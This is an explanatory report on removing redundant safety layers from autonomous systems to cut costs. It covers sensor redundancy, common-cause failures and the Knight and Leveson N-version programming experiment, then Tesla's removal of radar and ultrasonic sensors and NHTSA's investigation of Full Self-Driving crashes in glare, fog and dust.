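# Removing redundant safety layers from autonomous systems to cut costs

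## What is a redundant safety layer, and what is lost when one goes?

A redundant safety layer is a component, person or check that can prevent harm when another part of a system fails, but that the system doesn't need when nothing fails. Examples include a radar unit alongside a car's cameras, an employee who sits at the wheel of an experimental self-driving car, and a program that monitors another program's output and stops the machine when the output looks wrong.

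Engineers add such layers because single parts fail. Firms later remove some of them because the layer costs money, gets in the way, or seems idle now that the main system has improved so much. Tesla's removal of radar from its cars is a well-known example. Removing a layer isn't necessarily reckless, since a layer that never catches anything is useless and some layers cause problems of their own. But it is hard to tell which layers are useless, because on an ordinary day they look the same as vital ones.

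### Second channels and oversight layers

The word "redundancy" covers two different arrangements. A second channel does the same job as the first in a different way, as when a camera and a radar can both detect a stopped truck ahead. An oversight layer monitors whatever does the job and can warn, block or take over. Safety drivers, alarms and software checks are oversight layers.

Removing a second channel gives a system less information, while removing an oversight layer leaves its information and capability unchanged but lets its mistakes take effect uncorrected. Unlike a second channel, oversight starts only after the main system has gone wrong, and someone or something must then notice the error in time to act.

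Many real systems combine redundant channels with oversight by running two programs and comparing their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two examples. On the Airbus A310, separate programs on two microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the wing. The system compared their outputs continuously and disconnected itself, after a short delay, if they differed by too much. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and a disagreement between them turned the lights red. Both designs depend on having a safe fallback. The crew can land without the automatic flap control, and a train can wait at a red light. A car in the fast lane of a highway has no equally safe option when its sensors disagree.

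### What cameras, radar and lidar measure

A camera is cheap and records enough detail for software to read a sign or tell a cyclist from a post. But it doesn't measure distance directly, so software has to work that out from the geometry. It also depends on light from the scene, so darkness, a low sun, heavy rain and fog all degrade the image.

Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023) explains that the delay gives the distance to an object, and the change in distance over a rapid series of measurements gives its speed towards or away from the car. The waves are about 4 millimetres long, much larger than a fog droplet, so fog hardly scatters them. Radar can also detect a vehicle hidden from view, sometimes a few seconds before a camera or lidar could. It is weaker at measuring direction, because its angular resolution is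 usually coarser than one degree, and one degree at 100 metres spans about 1.7 metres, or half a traffic lane. Nearby surfaces also produce mirror-like reflections at this wavelength, which fill the data with clutter and false objects.

Lidar times laser pulses instead. It produces a dense three-dimensional map, accurate to a fraction of a degree, but costs more than ordinary automotive radar. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) note in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that surfaces that absorb the laser light weaken the return. Weather weakens it too. Fog is close to the worst case for scattering because its droplets are close in size to the laser's wavelength. Srivastav and Mandal modelled a 200-metre path through dense fog with visibility of 50 metres. By their formula for San Francisco-type fog, roughly one part in seven million of the laser light gets through,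 while the radar signal is nearly unaffected. In rain, the same model shows radar losing slightly more of its signal than lidar, though neither loses much, and false returns from the drops are a bigger problem.

Those results are calculations, but road data are consistent with them, at least for radar. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites recordings from trucks in which radar detection stayed stable across fog and rain. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) recorded all three sensors under controlled rain and fog, by day and by night. They used the recordings to develop a method that detects when a sensor has degraded, which part of its data is affected and how badly. In a car, degradation detection is software that warns the driver when the cameras' view is too poor. It is an oversight layer, because it monitors the cameras but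 adds no view of the road.

A camera-only system drives using cameras, without radar or lidar. A multi-sensor system combines cameras with radar, lidar or both. Its software merges their readings into one estimate of the surroundings, a process called sensor fusion.

### Supervised cars, driverless cars and the regulator

How much a lost sensor matters depends on whether a human is also watching the road. US rules use a scale of driving automation from the engineering body SAE. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines the levels. It comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that investigates vehicle defects and can seek recalls. At Level 2 the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the human driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". At Level 3 the car does all the driving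 in some circumstances but may alert the human to take over. At Level 4 it needs no standby human as long as it stays within set conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

The most important distinction for safety layers is between supervised systems, which rely on a person in the car to watch and intervene, and driverless systems, which have no such person. The driver of a supervised car is therefore a redundant safety layer, quite possibly the last one. If a firm removes the radar, a supervised car still has that human backup and a driverless car doesn't. A car's legal category doesn't settle which kind it is, because NHTSA classifies a prototype by what it will do when mature. A test car with a safety operator on board can therefore count as an automated driving system.

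The Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires named companies (106 of them in the spring of 2026) to tell NHTSA about certain crashes in which the automation was running during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Companies have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For systems at Level 3 and above, the five-day rule also covers crashes in which a vehicle needs towing, and many lesser crashes go into a monthly report. NHTSA expects about 3,700 crash reports a year from Level 2 systems and 5,400 from the more automated ones. Companies do not have to report miles driven, so crash rates cannot be calculated from these reports alone.

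### The chance that both layers fail

Call the two layers A and B. Harm gets through only when both fail, and the chance of that is:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails)

The second factor equals B's ordinary failure rate only if the failures are independent. People get it wrong by using that rate even when the failures are related.

Suppose a car's camera misses 1 hazard in 10,000 and its radar misses 1 in 100. Over a million hazards, the camera misses 100 on average. If the radar's misses are independent of the camera's, the radar catches all but one of those 100. Removing the radar therefore raises the number of missed hazards from 1 to 100, even though the radar is the less reliable sensor.

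If the radar still misses 1 hazard in 100 overall but misses half of the hazards that the camera misses, perhaps because both have trouble detecting the same objects, the pair misses 50 hazards in a million, or 1 in 20,000. Removing the radar then only doubles the risk.

Each sensor performs the same on its own in both cases, so a firm that tested the camera and the radar separately would get the same two numbers each time. It could not tell from them whether removing the radar would double its risk or multiply it by a hundred. To find out, it would need to measure how often the radar detects the hazards the camera missed, and there are only 100 of those in a million.

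The ratios can also mislead in the other direction. A unique catch is a dangerous failure that one layer stopped and no other layer would have. The radar makes 99 unique catches per million hazards in the first case and 50 in the second. The "hundredfold" removal therefore lets through only about twice as many extra misses as the "twofold" one, although its ratio is fifty times as large. Both removals leave the car with a camera that misses 100 hazards per million, so the ratio mostly reflects how good the pair was before, and unique catches are a better measure of the safety lost.

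The formula also assumes that the car acts whenever either sensor detects the hazard, which real fusion software doesn't always do. In the older design, known as late fusion, each sensor's software produces its own list of objects, and another program decides how much weight to give each list. Srivastav and Mandal point out that this program may keep discounting radar's data on an object's shape in bad weather, when radar has become the more reliable source. A correct radar detection that the program overrules counts as a failure in the formula. The formula also leaves out false alarms, such as braking for an object that isn't there. Knight and Leveson note that adding parts to a system can even lower its overall reliability, because there is more to go wrong.

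### When one cause takes out both

A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that disables two layers at once, so that the second gives little protection. In cars, for example, fog dims the camera's view and scatters the lidar's laser, so lidar is a poor backup for a camera on a foggy night, however well it works in clear air. Similarly, low sun through the windshield can dazzle a supervising driver and the forward camera together. Radar is a valuable addition to a camera largely because it works differently and is impaired by different conditions.

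Little is known about how often car sensors fail together. Possenti and colleagues reviewed the research on faults in cameras, lidar and radar and found that earlier surveys and test tools barely cover compound faults. Most of the work examines one sensor at a time, though one testing framework injects several faults that share an environmental cause, and another study adds noise to camera and lidar simultaneously.

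The design can also contain a shared cause of failure. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Copies of a part that wear out at random may well fail at different times, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the same conclusion "is not immediate for software", which fails because of design mistakes rather than wear.

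Some engineers hoped to get around this by having different people produce separate designs. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will almost never be wrong on the same input. Knight and Leveson suspected that people working alone still tend to make the same mistakes, and they ran an experiment to test this.

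Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote eighteen, all for the same simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the task with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and checked the results against a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

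Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 cases would have had multiple failures. That gap is some 100 standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance.

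The counts of shared failures show what this does to a backup. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times in the million. Suppose a firm had backed it up with version 20, from Irvine, which failed on fewer than one case in a thousand. Version 20 failed on every one of those 323 cases. Version 12, also from Irvine and also better than 99.9% reliable, failed on only one of them. Two backups with similar records on paper would have given no protection in one case and nearly complete protection in the other. (A failure here meant any error among 241 results, so two programs could be wrong in different ways, and a comparison between them might still have raised an alarm.)

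Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of all the faults turned up in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If testing does have that effect, two well-tested layers could be more alike in their remaining failures than two untested ones.

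The experiment used one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. Knight and Leveson concluded only that a system of several versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures would predict, not that it is useless. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, goes further. It argues that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at all at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. Interest in the subject has recently revived because language models have made programs easier to write, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026)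 reports that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. If a single model writes all of them, there is even less reason to assume independence than there was with the experiment's 27 students.

### Why the loss is hard to see

Removing a layer saves money from the next unit produced, and a firm can calculate that saving to the cent, but the loss of safety takes much longer to appear. Without radar, the camera in the example will miss an average of one hazard in its first 10,000, and there is a better than one-in-three chance that it will miss none. A firm could easily mistake that clean record for proof that the radar was unnecessary.

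A working safety layer also leaves little record. When the radar detects something the camera missed, the car brakes and continues its trip. NHTSA describes the Standing General Order as an "early-warning mechanism" for defects, but in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) it declined to widen the reporting rules, saying that requiring companies to report near misses and successful automated interventions would increase their burden. The federal crash reports therefore leave out the crashes that safety layers prevented.

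## What did Tesla remove, and why?

A Tesla built in early 2021 had eight cameras, one forward-facing radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors, as Jin reported in *Despite Safety Questions, Tesla Sticks With Autopilot Cameras Without Radar Sensor*. Ultrasonic sensors judge short distances by timing pulses of sound, and mostly help with parking. By the end of 2022, Tesla had stopped fitting radar to the cars it built for North America and had begun to drop the ultrasonic sensors.

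Two products relied on these sensors. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving, or FSD, is a more expensive package that also responds to traffic lights and, in later versions, steers through city streets. Despite their names, both required a driver to supervise them.

### Radar first, then the parking sensors

Tesla first removed radar from its two most popular models, the Model 3 and Model Y. In late May 2021, it announced in a support document that those cars would come without radar in North America "beginning with deliveries in May 2021", as quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla Says Model 3/Y Deliveries From May 2021 No Longer Include Radar* (2021). NHTSA dated the change to cars built from 27 April, according to Green Car Reports.

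The new cars could do less than the old ones. Tesla capped Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, at 75 mph and made it leave a longer gap to the car ahead. Two other features might be switched off at delivery: Smart Summon, which drives the car across a parking lot to its owner, and Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance, which steers a drifting car back into its lane. Tesla said it would start restoring features "in the weeks ahead", according to HotHardware's *Tesla Model 3, Model Y Ditch Radar To Adopt Camera-Based 'Tesla Vision'*.

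Full restoration took much longer. Tesla North's *Tesla Launches Camera-Based Autopilot for Model S/X, as Radar Dropped* and Motor Authority both reported that in February 2022, nine months later, Tesla was still capping Autosteer at 80 mph in cars without radar. Electrek (2022) reported that the 75 mph cap lasted until May 2022, which conflicts with an 80 mph cap in February. In October 2022, Thubron wrote in *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* that Tesla had since lifted the restrictions. But Templeton (2022) wrote in *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors* that Autopilot still hadn't returned to its old speeds more than a year after the change. These accounts would conflict less if Tesla raised the cap in steps and stopped short of the original limit. In any case, some cap lasted at least nine months.

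Tesla dropped radar from the Model S and Model X in mid-February 2022, again only in North America. It changed these models later because it sold fewer of them. Cars for other markets kept radar for a while, but by late 2022 Tesla wrote in *Tesla Vision Update* that its cars relied on cameras "in most regions around the globe".

Tesla also stopped using radars it had already installed. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported that version 9 of the FSD test software, released in July 2021, ignored radar input. Teslarati's *Tesla tells new FSD Beta members their cars will use Pure Vision* reported that this applied even to test cars with radar.

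The best document on this is Tesla's service bulletin *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023), issued in March and revised in June. It covers North American Model S cars from 2021 and 2022. With software version 2022.20.9 or later, these cars switched from radar to camera data for Autopilot and active safety features. Tesla told its technicians to unplug the radar, cap the connector, tie it out of the way, and change the car's radar setting from "CONTI_ARS410", a unit from the German supplier Continental, to "NONE". Tesla allowed about 11 minutes (0.18 hours) for the job and classed the matter as "non-safety-related".

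Tesla next removed the ultrasonic sensors, starting in October 2022 with new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Taiwan. It planned to extend the change to the Model S and Model X in 2023. The cars were delivered without Park Assist (which warns of nearby objects at under 5 mph), Autopark, Summon and Smart Summon. Tesla promised to restore these features "in the near future", once they reached "performance parity" with cars that still had the sensors, as quoted in *Tesla announced today that they are transitioning away from ultrasonic sensors*. Templeton found almost all the ultrasonic functions still missing later that autumn. Tesla therefore applied its parity test to restoring the features, after it had already removed the sensors.

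### The technical case against radar

Tesla argued publicly that its cameras had become so good that radar now made the system worse. On 10 April 2021, chief executive Elon Musk tweeted, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He chose vision because he considered it much more precise, and he thought it better to "double down on vision" than to do sensor fusion, as *Tesla All-In For Computer Vision* reported.

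Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, expanded on the tweet that June in a talk at a research conference. He said vision was "like 100×" better than radar, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop*. When one sensor is that much better, he said, the other starts to hold the system back and contribute noise.

*Tesla Vision*, an anonymous set of notes on the talk, describes his examples. Under very hard braking, the radar lost track of the car ahead and had to find it again. Manhole covers could return a stronger echo than the car in front and set off the emergency brake, and bridges caused needless slowdowns. In another clip, the older camera-and-radar system picked up a stationary object 110 metres away, while the new system was already slowing at 180 metres. The extra 70 metres gives about two more seconds at 75 mph. These are real faults,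 but Tesla chose the clips, and a handful of them can't show how often the radar was right when the cameras were wrong.

In private, Musk made a narrower case against radar than he did in public. Around the time of the change, he told a journalist that "a very high resolution radar would be better than pure vision," but that no such radar existed, according to a message published in Electrek's *Tesla engineers tried to convince Elon Musk not to give up radar* (2023). Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) later reported that, in the same exchange, Musk wrote that cameras alone would probably be safer than cameras with the radar then available. The journalist replied that high-definition radars were already on the market, and Musk didn't respond to that point. His objection was to the radar Tesla was buying. If such radars were available in 2021,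 Tesla could have switched to a better one instead of removing radar, so the technical argument alone doesn't explain its choice, and cost must have played some part.

Tesla also later defended the change by citing safety ratings. In October 2022, according to Thubron, it said that the Model 3 and Model Y had kept or improved their active safety ratings in the United States and Europe after losing radar, and that they did better at braking automatically for pedestrians. Teslarati reported that Tesla had acknowledged that when the first cars without radar shipped, neither NHTSA nor the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a body funded by insurers, had rated that version.

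### What an extra sensor costs

After leaving Tesla in 2022, Karpathy explained the removals again in an interview that Templeton summarised point by point. He talked much more about cost than he had before, especially the costs that come with a part beyond its price.

A sensor costs money, and problems with its supply can hold up production. Suppliers change their parts, and each change means more work on the software. Every unit needs calibrating for sensor fusion to work properly. Storing and processing the sensor's readings alongside the video makes the code and data systems larger. All this takes engineers away from vision, which Karpathy thought was the most important part of the problem. He connected the argument with Musk's maxim that "the best part is no part".

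The argument depends on Karpathy's premise that vision, which almost everyone agrees is necessary for driving, should also be sufficient. If it is, a second sensor takes money and attention and contributes very little. But cameras that are good enough for a supervised car may not be good enough for a driverless one.

Jesse Levinson, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Zoox, told Templeton that extra sensors add work and noise, but that good fusion software can handle both and the benefit is worth it. But a robotaxi earns fares all day, which can cover the price of an expensive sensor, while a carmaker has to recover that price from a single sale. Templeton estimated that each part adds two to five times its own cost to a car's list price. He also pointed out that Tesla wanted its software to run on cars it had already sold, with at most a minor refit.

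He disagreed with Karpathy mainly about timing. Other developers expected that cameras might one day be enough, and planned to drop their extra sensors after they had a working product.

### Parts, prices and the chip shortage

Tesla gave no reason in its announcement beyond the move to camera vision. InsideEVs noted that if Tesla was cutting costs, buyers weren't benefiting, since it had recently raised prices by $500 and kept them there. HotHardware expected Tesla's cost per car to fall because the radar and its supporting hardware would go, but gave no figure. Even a $10 saving per car would come to $5 million over 500,000 cars.

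The change also came during a worldwide chip shortage. Tesla's announcement didn't give the shortage as a reason, but a lack of radars could explain why Tesla started with its best-selling models in one market, since dropping radar from those cars would leave more for its other models and markets. Starting with those models would also make sense if Tesla only wanted the largest saving or the most data from camera-only cars.

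Tesla reportedly dropped another backup part because of the chip shortage. In late 2021, it left out one of the two electronic control units in the steering of some cars made in China to meet its sales goals for the quarter. Autoblog (2022), relaying a CNBC report that drew on two employees and internal correspondence, put the number at tens of thousands of cars. Tesla decided not to tell customers, reasoning that the part was a redundant backup that Level 2 features didn't need. This makes it more plausible that the shortage affected the radar decision, but doesn't show that it did. Musk had wanted to drive with cameras alone for years before chips ran short, so the shortage could at most explain why the change came that spring.

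### What former employees remembered

The history of Musk's preference comes mostly from a December 2021 investigation by *The New York Times*, which Deccan Herald republished. The *Times* interviewed 19 people who had worked on Autopilot during the previous decade. All of them spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, and Musk didn't respond to the paper's questions.

Three of them remembered Musk repeatedly telling the team that people drive with two eyes, so cars should be able to drive with cameras. Four said he questioned whether radar was worth the "headache and expense" of buying it from other companies and integrating it. Some staff argued for keeping radar and adding other sensors that work better in heavy rain, snow and bright sun. Eight former Autopilot engineers called the comparison with eyes deeply flawed. Three people said, however, that some engineers agreed with Musk because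 radar was not always accurate and its data was hard to reconcile with the cameras'.

The same interviews show that Tesla wavered over radar. In May 2016 Tesla driver Joshua Brown died when Autopilot failed to recognise a truck crossing the road. His car had a camera and a radar, and Tesla has never publicly explained why the radar didn't prevent the crash. That autumn Tesla hired a radar specialist and began to develop its own radar. The specialist left 16 months later after a dispute over wiring, others followed, and Tesla downgraded the project to research.

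Musk had also turned down an oversight layer. In 2015 an engineering manager, Hal Ockerse, proposed a chip and other hardware to monitor Autopilot's physical components and provide backup if one stopped working. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said Musk refused because it would slow the project down, not because of the hardware's price.

Former employees told *The Washington Post* (March 2023) that just before Tesla removed radar, some engineers were "aghast" and asked a trusted former executive how to talk Musk out of it. In the passages that Electrek quoted, the engineers feared that raindrops or bright sunlight would blind the cameras and lead to crashes, and Musk overruled them. The paper's sources also described more crashes and near misses afterwards, a claim that needs to be checked against crash data. Autoblog's (2023) summary of the article says that Musk wanted to eliminate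 radar "to cut costs".

### Did cost drive the decision?

Cost was certainly one of Tesla's reasons. Karpathy said so on the record, and four people independently told *The New York Times* that Musk complained about the expense. But the claim that Tesla gave up radar mainly to save the price of the part has much weaker support. It rests on anonymous recollections, and the reporting described here includes no internal document showing such a calculation.

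Tesla's treatment of its existing cars also counts against that claim. Switching off a radar that a customer has already paid for saves nothing on hardware, and Tesla then paid technicians to unplug some of them. The decision makes more sense if Tesla thought the radar was doing harm, or if it wanted to save engineers' time by no longer maintaining separate software for cars with and without radar. The most likely explanation is that Musk had long wanted a camera-only car, that the engineering work of combining radar and camera data strengthened his view, and that cheaper production was an added benefit.

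### What Tesla had published when the first cars shipped

Tesla had published very little about the change. Musk said on Twitter in May 2021 that the company had tested the safety implications of going without radar, but he gave no details. Karpathy gave a fuller account in his talk, three weeks after customers began receiving cars without radar.

According to that talk, as reported in TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), Tesla built a training set of one million ten-second videos, in which people, software and radar data had together labelled six billion objects with their distance and speed. Tesla then ran the new vision software in customers' cars in what it calls shadow mode, recording the software's conclusions without letting it control the car. Engineers compared the results with the old software, the radar and the driver's actions. More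 than 200 automatic triggers picked out clips that needed attention, including those in which camera and radar disagreed. The team went through this cycle of testing, correcting errors and retraining seven times.

This is a sensible way to test a replacement, and it would have let Tesla count the real hazards that the radar detected and the cameras missed. Accounts of the talk don't include that count. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* reports that vision alone had higher precision and recall than the fused system, meaning that a larger share of its detections were real and it found more of the objects present. But an average over all driving mostly reflects clear conditions, so it could improve even if performance in fog got worse.

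Karpathy showed objects being tracked through dust and snow. According to the anonymous notes, though, the dust example came from the offline labelling software, which, unlike a car reacting in real time, could use frames from after the dust cloud as well as before it to work out where a vehicle must have been.

The notes also include some early crash data. The new software had covered 15 million miles, 1.7 million of them on Autopilot, and the old system had averaged one crash per five million miles. Torque News' *Tesla Director of Artificial Intelligence Adrej Karpathy Explains Neural Net Development* (2021) adds that there had been no crashes in the 1.7 million Autopilot miles, although it treats the miles as simulation data. Even if people drove all of them on real roads, they are weak evidence that the new software was as safe as the old. The old system would have averaged 0.34 crashes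 over that distance. Equally safe software would have had a 71% chance of recording none, and software three times as dangerous would have had a 36% chance.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July 2026, the federal regulator NHTSA asked Tesla for any validation in poor visibility that it had carried out "before or after the transition to a vision-only system in 2021". It also asked for comparisons between versions of the system, "if they exist", and for material underlying an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

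### Has any Tesla regained radar?

Tesla put radar back into some new cars. Electrek reported in March 2023 that the company was including a high-resolution radar in its latest set of sensors, and InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* linked it to cars with the new Hardware 4 computer. This fits Musk's earlier comments about wanting a better radar.

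But a Tesla with a radar doesn't necessarily use it to drive, as the owners of those Model S cars found out. NHTSA's letter of July 2026 still refers to a "vision-only" system for detecting and responding to objects, which suggests that FSD was not using the new radar. The agency has asked Tesla to describe the role of each sensor in every version of FSD from 2020 to 2026, and Tesla's answer should show whether FSD was using the radar.

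## What have US investigators found about Tesla's camera-only system?

NHTSA has investigated two problems in Teslas that drive by camera alone and hasn't found a safety defect in either case. One investigation, opened in 2024 and apparently still open, concerns cars that don't warn the driver in time when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. The other, opened in 2022 and closed in June 2026, concerned cars that slow sharply when nothing is ahead of them. NHTSA didn't set out in either investigation to decide whether Tesla should have kept radar. But it can demand internal documents that outsiders couldn't otherwise get, so its files are some of the best public evidence on what happened after Tesla removed radar.

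### The crash in Arizona

Just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, a collision between two vehicles closed one lane of Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. Two people who had stopped in a Toyota 4Runner were on foot, helping to manage traffic. A Tesla Model Y struck the 4Runner and one of the two, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. The public broadcaster KQED reported this account from police. (NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, probably because it was past midnight in Universal Time.) Tesla later settled a lawsuit over the crash, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, so that case won't produce a verdict on what the car did.

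The Tesla, a 2021 Model Y, was running FSD. It may have had a radar, since Tesla only stopped fitting them to that model partway through 2021. Even if it did, FSD probably wasn't using it, because the software had begun ignoring radar in July 2021.

Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. Companies have to report a fatal crash within days of learning about it, and NHTSA hasn't said when Tesla learned about this one. The agency later opened a separate audit of Tesla's late reports. It told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had found "numerous" reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier.

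By October 2024 NHTSA had reports of four crashes in which a Tesla running FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The Rimrock crash was the only fatal one, and another involved an injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October.

### What each stage means

NHTSA starts with a preliminary evaluation, gathering crash reports and company data to judge whether a problem deserves a closer look. It can then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed study of the design and how it performs. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes an engineering analysis as the agency's highest level of investigation and often its last step before a recall, though it can also end without one.

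On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the Tesla case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The number of crashes had risen from four to nine, still with one death. The number of cars covered had risen from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754 because the case now included 2025 and 2026 models. The new total is an estimate of all the cars equipped with FSD in the listed model years, not a count of cars found to be faulty.

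The investigation also can't show whether cars were safer with radar. It covers models going back to 2016, many of which were built with radar, but NHTSA describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras in all of them, so there is no group of radar-using cars for comparison. No one can calculate a crash rate from nine crashes without knowing how far FSD drove in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage in poor visibility.

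The alleged defect has also become narrower. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined it as FSD's failure "to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility conditions", which covers both how the car drives in fog and what it tells the driver. By March 2026, it was the degradation detection system's failure to recognise degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately. Under this definition, a Tesla that can't see through dust but gives a prompt and clear warning doesn't have the defect. If NHTSA seeks a recall, the remedy is therefore more likely to be a software update to the warnings than a new sensor.

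Ordinary rain and darkness don't count as reduced visibility in this investigation if the car can deal with them using its wipers and headlights.

### Why the warnings came too late

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage of the investigation, reports that Tesla built its degradation detection system when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. Tesla sent the system to new and existing cars as a software update. In effect, it gave up radar as a second channel and added an oversight layer that only helps if the driver can take over.

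For that to work, the software has to recognise that the cameras are impaired and alert the driver. The driver then has to understand the alert, find the hazard and brake or steer in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software didn't detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras, or it gave no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred".

NHTSA hasn't published the warning times, but I estimate roughly that a driver at 70 mph needs a warning nearly four seconds before the car would reach a stopped vehicle to avoid hitting it by braking alone. This assumes the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, though someone who has been looking at a phone will need longer, and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. The car covers about 31 metres every second at 70 mph and would need about 117 metres to stop.

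Tesla's responses to NHTSA revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each one, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the driving software and the software meant to catch its failures had both failed at the same time.

This looks like a common-cause failure. Tesla hasn't published the design of its degradation detector, but in its questions NHTSA treats it as a classifier whose training data should include examples of fog, glare and dust. If the detector uses the same camera images as FSD, anything that degrades those images can affect both. Low sun and dust can also impair the driver's view, so the driver isn't fully independent of the cameras either.

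Radar works well in glare and fog, so it might have detected some of the vehicles that FSD missed in these crashes. But Tesla's old radar produced false echoes, which made its detections of stationary objects harder to trust. That could have mattered in Arizona, where the Model Y hit a stopped vehicle. NHTSA has published no analysis of what radar would have detected in any of the nine crashes.

### How many crashes there were

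The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Standing General Order or media reports were the source for seven of the nine crashes, and NHTSA lists the manufacturer as the source for the other two.

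NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related. It listed them in the document that opened the engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The closing document has the same title and date. The total would rise to 15 if all six proved to be related, but NHTSA was still counting nine when it wrote to Tesla in July.

### Tesla's two fixes

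Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona crash. NHTSA gives both dates without drawing a conclusion. The timing suggests a connection, and if there was one, Tesla must have seen room for improvement in the system before NHTSA opened its investigation.

Tesla later reviewed the nine crashes and concluded that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of them. This is a weak result, because Tesla did the analysis itself and affecting a crash could mean anything from preventing it to sounding an alert slightly sooner. Tesla did not claim that the update would have made a difference in the other six. As of March 2026, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

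The other fix is to the cameras' view. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said a technique it called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. A camera's sensor measures how much light reaches each pixel, and a processor normally turns those measurements into a picture, losing some detail in the brightest and darkest areas. The name suggests that Tesla's driving software now works from the raw measurements, which would keep more of that detail.

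This could well help with glare, but it can't recover detail from pixels that the sun has already saturated. It should help less with fog and dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results, the hardware and software versions that have the feature, and an assessment of whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash.

NHTSA also wants to know whether Tesla changed the thresholds for its degradation warnings because of photon counting. Warning about glare less often makes sense if the cameras do handle it better, but if Tesla has overestimated the improvement, it will have weakened the warnings in conditions where drivers still need them. According to Transport Topics, Tesla also says it has changed the cameras on older vehicles.

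### A quieter alert

In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked why Tesla made these changes and whether it had studied their effect on safety or on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

Tesla's reason isn't public, but it may have been a good one. Drivers learn to ignore an alarm that often sounds when nothing is wrong, and a softer alert for mild degradation could make the serious alerts stand out more. However, a driver looking out of the side window can hear a chime but won't see a yellow message on the screen. The chime was a small redundant safety layer for inattentive drivers.

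NHTSA gives only the year of this change, so it isn't clear whether Tesla made it before or after starting the June update. The agency has also asked whether drivers can swipe the alerts away or turn them off.

### Did the drivers know they were the backup?

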